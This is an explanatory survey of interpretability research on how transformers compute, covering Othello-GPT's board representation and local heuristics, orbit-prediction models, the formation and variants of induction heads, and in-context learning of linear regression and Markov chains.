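Othello-GPT has eight layers, about 25 million weights and one token for each playable square. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. They also trained a version without the games that begin with one particular opening move, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the model can't have simply memorized the games.

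### Probing for the board

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. A linear probe for one square computes three scores from the residual stream x, one for each possible state of the square:

score(state) = w(state) · x

The probe predicts the state with the highest score. Li and colleagues used the states black, white and empty, and their linear probes were wrong for more than 20 percent of squares at every layer of the network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong for as few as 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe was wrong for about 26 percent on an untrained network, so the probe alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

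Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes classify squares with up to 99.6 percent accuracy when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the model has no fixed direction for black that a linear probe could find.

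Both teams then edited the represented board to test whether the model uses it. Nanda and colleagues, for example, added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream and checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal with that disc turned over. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions had an average of 2.7 errors (wrong or missing moves) without the edit and 0.1 with it. Li and colleagues obtained similar results with a more complicated editing method, even for boards that no legal game can produce. The model therefore uses its board to choose moves, including on boards it can't have memorized.

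### One rule on four squares

A step-by-step method would start with the four central discs and update the board after each move by looking in all eight directions from the new disc and flipping any enclosed discs. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game because each update would take at least one more layer. If it completes the board in layer 5 at one move, it can use that board at the next move only from layer 6 on. As Nanda and colleagues point out, the model would need about as many layers as the game has moves.

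In 2024, researchers instead studied what individual neurons do. Their best guess, in an interim report, was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends that work and cites an example from it, a neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0). The neuron's rule is that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player.

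These four squares form a line from the edge to the center. D4 is one of the squares that hold a disc from the start, which may be why the rule doesn't check it. Suppose White has just played A4:

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Squares the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, white | white, white, white | 3 |
| black, white, black | white, white, black | 2 |
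| white, black, black | white, black, black | 1 |
| black, black, black (no white disc encloses them) | black, black, black | 0 |

In the last two cases, A4 is legal only because it captures discs along another line. The rule can't distinguish these cases from the others because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not on whose discs are there.

Attention heads supply information about earlier moves. If B4 has not been played, a neuron in layer 0 fires and suppresses the neuron in layer 1. When the rule fires and is wrong, the model doesn't represent the squares correctly until later layers.

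Because the residual stream represents the board linearly, such corrections can work by addition. In an invented example, the A4 neuron wrongly adds 2 points to "white" for C4, and two neurons with other rules each add 1.5 points to "black", so the total correctly favors black by 1 point. The 2024 team found that the represented state of a square often shifts back and forth in layers 0 to 4 and mostly settles around layer 5, as expected if the model adds up many fallible rules.

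### From the board to legal moves

The rules for choosing moves are more exact. A move is legal if at least one of several patterns is on the board, such as an empty square, an opposing disc and one's own disc in a line. There are 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. In layers 4 to 6, the 2024 team found neurons that detect groups of patterns making the same move legal. These neurons covered 75 percent of all patterns with almost no errors. A complete set of such detectors would determine the legal moves for any correctly represented board, so this stage is more like a lookup table than a collection of rough cues.

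Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. This is useful because playing in a corner can't be legal in the first few moves. Other neurons, in the last layer, lower the logits of legal moves. The researchers suspect that these neurons even out the probabilities, because every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

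The researchers then removed the neurons whose trees matched a given pattern and compared the effect in positions where that pattern made a move legal with the effect in positions where another pattern did. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the matching positions and 8 percent of the others. The labels therefore predict what the neurons do, but in most matching positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that mechanisms they had not found also contribute.

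### Could the rules be an algorithm in parallel?

Many narrow parts can form a general algorithm, as in modular addition, if one short description generates them all, such as a single test applied to each of the 60 squares. But the 2024 team found that the A4 rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, which suggests the model learned it separately.

The evidence is incomplete. The team could not rule out that a compact algorithm works alongside the heuristics, and more than half of the neurons in layer 5 cannot be accurately described by a small decision tree. Singh and colleagues also mention research by Maar that found circuits that flip discs across the whole board without using local rules.

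The model's method also seems to change during a game. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly and the first at which the model's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the legal predictions often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. Probe accuracy also fell late in the game. By then, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the model's internal board after move 30 changed its predictions almost as reliably as earlier edits did, so the model still uses that board.

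*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a 2026 philosophy paper, describes Othello-GPT as having a hidden internal model of the game's rules and board. The evidence is strong for the board but weaker for the rules. The A4 neuron helps produce an accurate board without applying the rule for capturing discs. Heuristics can therefore make up a world model, much as they can produce correct sums in Llama 3, so finding a world model does not establish how general the underlying computation is.

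### Does the model use the board in new tasks?

If a model has learned the structure behind its data, it should be able to use that structure in a new task after seeing only a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an "inductive bias probe", which examines a model's behavior instead of its activations. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each Othello board, trained a model on 100 move sequences with these labels, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

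A model that generalizes from the board should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board and unrelated labels to sequences that lead to different boards. In the first two columns below, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than chance. The other columns show accuracy on a separate test of three board properties, such as which color has more discs.

| Transformer | Same board | Different boards | More discs overall | More black discs in top or bottom half | More discs on the edges |
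|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Pretrained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

By the first two measures, pretraining on Othello didn't help the transformer and made it worse at distinguishing different boards. In four other types of network, pretraining raised the score for the same board but lowered the score for different boards. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models don't rely on the board when they generalize to new tasks.

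The last three columns complicate this conclusion, because pretraining made the transformer much better at learning properties of the board, so it had already learned something useful about them. The random labels are harder to learn because they are unrelated to anything else the model has learned, and 100 examples leave many ways to generalize. The test sequences also covered only the first ten moves of the game.

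Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained transformer was more likely to mistakenly treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they trained another type of network, Mamba, to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Predicting the next move requires only knowing which moves are legal, so training may not have rewarded a more complete representation of the board.

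### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, and it returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

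In a small test without fine-tuning, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions in five solar systems and about 2 percent of the forces, but weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. Such models have certainly encountered Newton's law in text, so they may have failed only because they didn't recognize where to apply it.

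Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighboring intervals started out with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's token vectors gave only a rough map of space (the best linear readout had an R² of 0.86). Without accurate distances, the model could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

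Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead of tokens and added noise to the training inputs to keep prediction errors from accumulating. A transformer with access to a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. When they restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force. The current and previous positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but too few to fit an ellipse reliably.

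The original result is therefore not evidence that transformers can't learn physical laws. Fitting ellipses is also a general procedure for a stated class of inputs, single planets orbiting a sun, but it doesn't give the forces that a new task might require.

### From a game to language

The finding that transformers represent the board has held up well in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board. According to Singh and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. These replications concern whether the board is represented, while the detailed evidence for local rules comes mainly from the original Othello-GPT.

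Unlike a general language model, Othello-GPT can also devote all its weights to one task, as the modular addition networks can. This could favor narrow rules, because the model has room for a separate rule about each group of squares. A language model has less room for each subject, so it might benefit more from shared procedures. But text is much less regular than Othello, and many of its patterns may have no compact rule.

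A language model could also follow the orderly method by writing down the board after each move, just as it can write out a long sum column by column. Othello-GPT can't do this because its vocabulary contains only moves.

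## Induction heads: continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text

An induction head applies one rule to every token in the vocabulary, whereas the A4 rule in Othello-GPT covers four squares. If the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the head predicts the token that followed it. Once a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the next "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer models without MLPs, and other researchers have since found them in much larger language models. Induction heads are the best-documented example of a mechanism that works the same way whatever the text is about.

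### How two heads continue a sequence

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies the previous token's identity into each position. In a later layer, the induction head attends to a position where the stored identity matches the current token, and copies that position's own token.

Suppose a model reads "zorp flim dack wug flim", with each made-up word as a single token:

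| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | zorp | flim | dack | wug | flim |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | zorp | flim | dack | wug |
| Does the mark match the current token, "flim"? | no | no | yes | no | no |

The induction head at position 5 attends to position 3 because that position has the mark "flim". It copies the token there, which raises the logit of "dack". If the text does continue with "dack", the same two heads predict "wug" next, because position 4 has the mark "dack". They can repeat a whole passage this way. A real tokenizer would split these words into fragments, and the heads would process each fragment as they process whole words here.

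An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position:

score = query(current position) · key(earlier position)

An induction head's query represents the current token, and its keys come from the marks. Position 3 gets a high score because "flim" precedes it, and the "dack" at that position hardly affects the score. The head uses separate weights to copy "dack". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw signs of another implementation in GPT-2. There, the earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then looks one position further on. Both versions need two layers, because heads in the same layer can't use each other's output.

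None of these steps depends on which tokens are involved. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a table covering every pair would need about 4.3 billion entries. Because those entries would be fixed, they still would not reflect that "dack" followed "flim" in this text.

The standard test for induction heads uses the same property. Researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, which it can't have learned in training, and calculate

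prefix-matching score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its match in the first copy

A head with a score of 0.9 puts 90 percent of its attention on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues count it as an induction head only if it also raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The rule is a general procedure for continuing repeated sequences, but only a heuristic for predicting text, since a word isn't always followed by the same word as before. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

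### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and the full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion weights. To measure how much a model learns from the text it is reading, the researchers compared its loss at two positions:

in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

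The score was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a score of 0.4 means this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

Induction heads formed during the same period, which came 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for the large models. The loss curve also had a visible bump in this period, where the loss briefly fell faster than before. At all other times, its decline gradually slowed. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

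Events that coincide may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this could be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, which might produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token:

new key = s × key(this token) + (1 − s) × key(previous token)

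The model learns the value of s, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from the small models. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads also reduced in-context learning, but attention and MLP layers interact, which makes it harder to tell how much the heads contribute. The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so they describe their evidence as causal for small models and correlational for large ones.

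Removing a few induction heads from a larger model may not show how much the model relies on such heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better several models predict a random sequence the second time it appears. Removing each model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of this improvement. The reduction was smallest in GPT-2 Large, one of the larger models, presumably because its other heads compensated.

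Induction heads also form early in other models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. About two thirds of the induction heads in the finished models met Xu's criterion within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training. But many other early induction heads later stopped meeting it and new ones formed, so the early and final sets overlapped by only about a third. Some of the heads that stopped meeting the criterion still contributed, because they had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, too late to show how suddenly its induction heads formed.

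### Why the circuit appears suddenly

An induction head needs the information that a previous-token head writes, but that information doesn't help with copying until the induction head uses it. While both heads are weak, improving either one barely reduces the loss. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by controlling parts of the circuit during training.

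Researchers trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences that contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give the repeated character's label. Labels were random in every sequence, so the model couldn't memorize which label belonged to which character. For a long time, it guessed between the two labels it had seen and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. It also did well on characters it hadn't seen in training, which shows that the matching rule was general.

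Singh and colleagues then fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training, a technique they call clamping. They found three parts that depend on one another: creating the marks, matching the current token to them, and copying the label. When the model had to learn only matching or only copying, with the other two parts clamped, the loss fell smoothly. When only the marks were clamped, the loss still dropped suddenly, but after about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Researchers had previously concentrated on the marks and the matching, and had usually assumed that copying was easy to learn.

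A simplified version of their toy model shows how a product of gradually changing parts produces a sudden drop. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the circuit works only to the extent that all three do:

loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

speed at which a improves = (1 − abc) × bc

If all three strengths are 0.1, the speed is about 0.01. If all three are 0.5, it is 0.22, so progress accelerates as the parts grow together. If b and c are already 1 while a is still 0.1, the speed is 0.9, about 90 times as high as when all three are 0.1. The full circuit therefore stays on a plateau for a long time, but each part would develop without one if the other two were already at full strength.

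This also explains how the data affects the timing. Singh and colleagues found that matching took longer to learn with more characters and copying took longer with more labels. Either change delayed the whole circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified task and transformer mathematically. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so an induction head would take about four times as long to emerge if the context were twice as long.

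The sharp rise in induction scores doesn't seem to require special training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training texts that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the scores rose within a short period. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the examples during that period.

Gradual changes inside the network come before a sudden change in performance, as in modular addition. But this is not grokking, because Olsson and colleagues never trained a model on the same data twice.

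### How much in-context learning depends on copying

A bump in the loss averaged over all text could mean that the model improved at many things at once. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, including abstract tasks. If so, the sudden formation of one circuit could have enabled a wide range of abilities.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) removed the incentive to copy during training. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, such as "Dursley" the second time "Mrs Dursley" appears. This excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the normally trained model correctly continued 93.7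 percent of repeated random sequences, and the other model 13.3 percent. A third model, for which they ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5 percent, so learning from fewer tokens did not cause the second model's low score.

The model trained without the incentive to copy showed no sudden change, but it still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy. In one such task, the prompt gives the capitals of several countries and the model has to supply the capital of another. These are the average accuracies on 34 tasks at the end of training:

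| | Ordinary model | Model without incentive to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples may contain the answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Examples never contain the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. The ordinary model apparently benefited from copying that answer, since it did worse when the researchers excluded cases where the examples contained it. Without those cases, both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

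Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the in-context learning score using only texts in which copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500, and the ordinary model's score no longer jumped. The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore mainly reflects copying. Almost a third of the tokens in ordinary text complete a pair of tokens that has already occurred, so one new mechanism can visibly lower the average loss without improving the model's other abilities.

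The main comparison used one training run per model, and accuracy was low, as one would expect from small models. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results. The altered training didn't eliminate all induction heads. According to the project page, one head still reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with 12 of 128 heads in the ordinary model. Weak induction heads might therefore have helped with the other tasks, but strong ones did not need to form suddenly for the model to learn those tasks.

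Ablations in fully trained models also separate copying from few-shot learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more, while removing function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, hurt few-shot tasks more. A model that must infer a task from examples may also go through more than one transition during training. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues trained models on such a problem in *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) and found several phases, each with a different circuit.

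### From tokens to words and meanings

A match-and-copy circuit can do more than copy text literally. In their model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found a head that both copied random sequences and helped translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier sentence that corresponded to the next word of the translation. They suggested that such heads match and copy abstract features instead of exact tokens.

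The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't test this idea, because they hold attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. One of its prompts mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally".

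Some heads copy information from "Aunt" to the following "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of these heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally". With "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads independently used the fact that "Sue" had followed "Mary" and the fact that "Sue" was part of an aunt's name. The same heads in a production model can therefore combine the exact rule with looser ones.

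Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found concept induction heads, which specialize in copying whole words. The Llama 2 tokenizer, for example, splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to repeat the word, an ordinary (token) induction head copies "w". To find concept induction heads, the researchers looked for heads that already make "ax" more likely as the token after that. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a word, where models tend to store its meaning, while token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied.

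Feucht and colleagues then removed the strongest heads of each type from Llama-2-7b and gave it lists of words to copy or transform:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | still works |
| Copy English words | still works | still works |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | still works | accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use their spelling or their meaning. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. Under the same conditions, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

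Concept induction heads also work across languages. Feucht and colleagues ran a model on a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, then copied the output of 80 of these heads into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads evidently supplied the meaning, while other parts of the model determined the language.

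Both types of induction head find the relevant earlier position and copy what is there, but they are mostly different heads. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept induction heads had copied tokens earlier in training, which suggests that one type can develop into the other. This pattern was less clear in Pythia, where the ablations also separated the two types less cleanly. Induction is better described as a family of similar circuits than as one circuit that handles every kind of match.

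A language model can use some of the same induction heads for text and speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined SpiritLM, which processes both. Of the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on text, 25 were also in the top 50 for speech. Removing the top heads for either text or speech substantially reduced in-context learning on a speech task, while removing random heads had little effect.

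### Finding the way around a grid of words

An induction circuit can also produce behavior that seems to require a more complex mechanism. In 2025, Park and colleagues arranged 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave the model a long random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid, but did not give it the layout. The model gradually learned to predict valid next steps, and its internal vectors for the words came to form a map of the grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganized its representations to solve the task.

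*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" and "house" have each followed "apple" in the walk, an induction circuit will predict both when "apple" appears again. Both predictions are valid because the walk only moves between neighbors, so the model can make them without representing where any word is on the grid.

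Arditi reproduced the task in Llama-3.1-8B, measuring accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid next words. Accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced it to about 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Removing 32 random heads only reduced it to about 0.85.

The map may be a by-product of the marks that previous-token heads leave. Each time "apple" appears, its vector also receives information about the neighbor that came before it. Averaged over many appearances, this gives

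average vector for "apple" ≈ apple + average of its neighbors

Words that are close together on the grid therefore have similar vectors. When Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, a two-dimensional projection of the result showed the grid. Removing Llama's induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the map remained, so having the map is not enough to solve the task. Removing the previous-token heads disrupted the map as well.

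These ablations show that induction circuits account for much of the model's accuracy, but the remaining 0.40 could come from weaker induction heads or from another mechanism. The formula also doesn't explain why the map becomes clear only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. Arditi notes that Lepori and colleagues found that models have difficulty using such maps for other spatial problems, as one would expect if the map is mostly a side effect of copying.

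## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

An induction head can supply an answer only if that answer occurs earlier in the text. But after "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a model can continue with "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. It must have inferred the task from the examples. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that this behavior looks the same as that of an ordinary learning algorithm, which takes training examples and returns predictions for new inputs. A model might have such an algorithm in its weights and be able to learn any rule from a large class. Alternatively, the examples might only indicate which previously learned task to perform.

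### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Researchers often study this question with linear regression because they can calculate the best possible answer. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), for example, each prompt contains several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input whose output the transformer has to predict. A hidden rule, y = w · x, produces each output y from its input x. The list of numbers w is random and differs between prompts, so the transformer has to infer it from the examples without any change to its own weights.

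One way to find w is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It starts with an estimate, usually w = 0, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error:

new w = w + (η/N) × [(y₁ − w · x₁) x₁ + … + (yₙ − w · xₙ) xₙ]

N is the number of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one step from w = 0, the prediction for the new input is

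prediction = (η/N) × [y₁ (x₁ · x_new) + … + yₙ (xₙ · x_new)]

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention head can compute this sum. The head uses the example inputs as keys, the new input as the query, and the example outputs as the information it copies. The equivalence is exact only for linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normally makes attention weights add up to 1.

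Take the rule y = 3x, with the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the new input 4. If η is 0.2, then η/N is 0.1:

| Example | Input x | Output y | Match with new input (x × 4) | y × match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 8 | 48 |

The total is 60, so the prediction is 0.1 × 60 = 6, half the correct answer of 12. The layer also subtracts its new estimates of the example outputs from the actual outputs, which leaves 1.5 and 3. A second layer can repeat the calculation with these remainders and add 0.1 × (1.5 × 4 + 3 × 8) = 3, which brings the prediction to 9. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

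### Do trained transformers use this method?

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer needs particular weights to carry out an algorithm, and that training may not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on new random problems at every step. After a correction for scale, its weights visibly matched those they had constructed by hand to carry out gradient descent, and a layer that averaged the two sets of weights performed equally well. When they tested the trained layer on inputs larger than any in training, its errors grew just as those of gradient descent do when the learning rate is too high for the data. This is strong evidence that the layer uses gradient descent, because the researchers compared the weights as well as the predictions.

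Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their behavior matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. This compensates for the error being more sensitive to changes in w in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) also argues that transformers learn a faster method than plain gradient descent.

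Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained standard transformers with softmax attention and MLP layers and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. Ordinary least squares directly calculates the w with the smallest squared error, and ridge regression does the same with a penalty on large values of w. On problems without noise, the best match depended on the number of layers:

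| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, but a poor match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

The main 16-layer model closely matched least squares even when the prompt had fewer examples than there are numbers in w. Infinitely many values of w then fit the examples perfectly, and the predictions of both the model and least squares correspond to the smallest one. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the model's predictions matched ridge regression with the best penalty for that amount of noise.

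Different calculations can produce the same predictions, so Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations. The probes could read the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, from around layer 7, and w from around layer 12. This order fits either method, and the probes can't show whether the model uses these values. The study shows that the larger transformers learn a method that works for linear functions in general, but not which algorithm they use.

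### How many tasks a model needs to see

Those transformers were trained with a new w in every prompt, so they had no fixed set of tasks to memorize. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) instead used a fixed set of tasks, each with its own w, and generated new examples of them throughout training. The researchers compared the transformer with two ideal methods. The first, the recall method, averages the w of all training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. It is the best possible method for the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, is the best method when w can be anything.

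To see how the two methods differ, suppose the training tasks are y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt contains the example (1, 5) from a new task, y = 5x. The recall method settles on a slope of 3, the closest value from training, and further examples don't bring it closer to 5. With the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, ridge regression gives 5/(1 + 0.25) = 4 after the first example, and its estimate approaches 5 as more examples follow.

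With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recall method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression. The threshold appeared when the researchers increased the number of examples per task. Up to about 16,000 tasks, more training made the transformer rely more on recall. From about 33,000 tasks, more training made it behave more like ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss. Above the threshold, the transformer also performed as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

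The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of values in w doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This increase is modest compared with the exponential growth in the number of training tasks needed to cover all possible w. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected from its effect in modular addition. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks.

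### Competing strategies

A transformer can also mix recall and general learning, and the mixture can change during training. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, which are tables that give the probability of each symbol after each other symbol. The researchers identified four strategies:

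| | Looks at how often symbols occur | Looks at which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls training chains | Finds chains with similar frequencies | Finds chains with similar transitions |
| Uses only the prompt | Predicts the most frequent symbols | Predicts what has followed the current symbol |

The strategy at the bottom right works best on new chains. It is a statistical version of the induction rule:

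P(B after A) = (1 + times B followed A) / (10 + times A occurred)

If B followed seven of the ten occurrences of A, this gives 8/20 = 0.4. A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the transformers' predictions almost perfectly, which suggests that several strategies can operate at once.

With 128 training chains, the transformer suddenly switched to the general strategy after about 600 training steps. Its predictions for new chains then slowly got worse again as it returned to recalling training chains. Park and colleagues found some evidence of this change inside the network, because they could reconstruct the training chains from the MLP neurons while the transformer relied on recall, but not while it used the general strategy. A transformer four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before the general strategy appeared, presumably because it had more room to memorize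 them.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such changes as a trade-off between accuracy on the training tasks and simplicity:

log odds of recall over the general strategy = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the recall strategy's loss is than the general strategy's on the training tasks, and ΔK reflects how much more complex the recall strategy is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. Early in training, N is small, so the simpler general strategy has the advantage. As N increases, the first term grows, and the advantage can shift to recall because it predicts the training tasks better. More training tasks delay this shift because they make recall more complex and reduce its advantage in loss.

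Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers for each type of problem (α, γ and one that adjusts the complexity term). In linear regression, their formula explained an average of 97 percent of the variation in the transformers' predictions. It did about as well on a classification problem and on estimating how often symbols occur. This is good evidence that the trade-off describes when transformers favor each strategy, but the analysis doesn't identify the circuits that carry them out.

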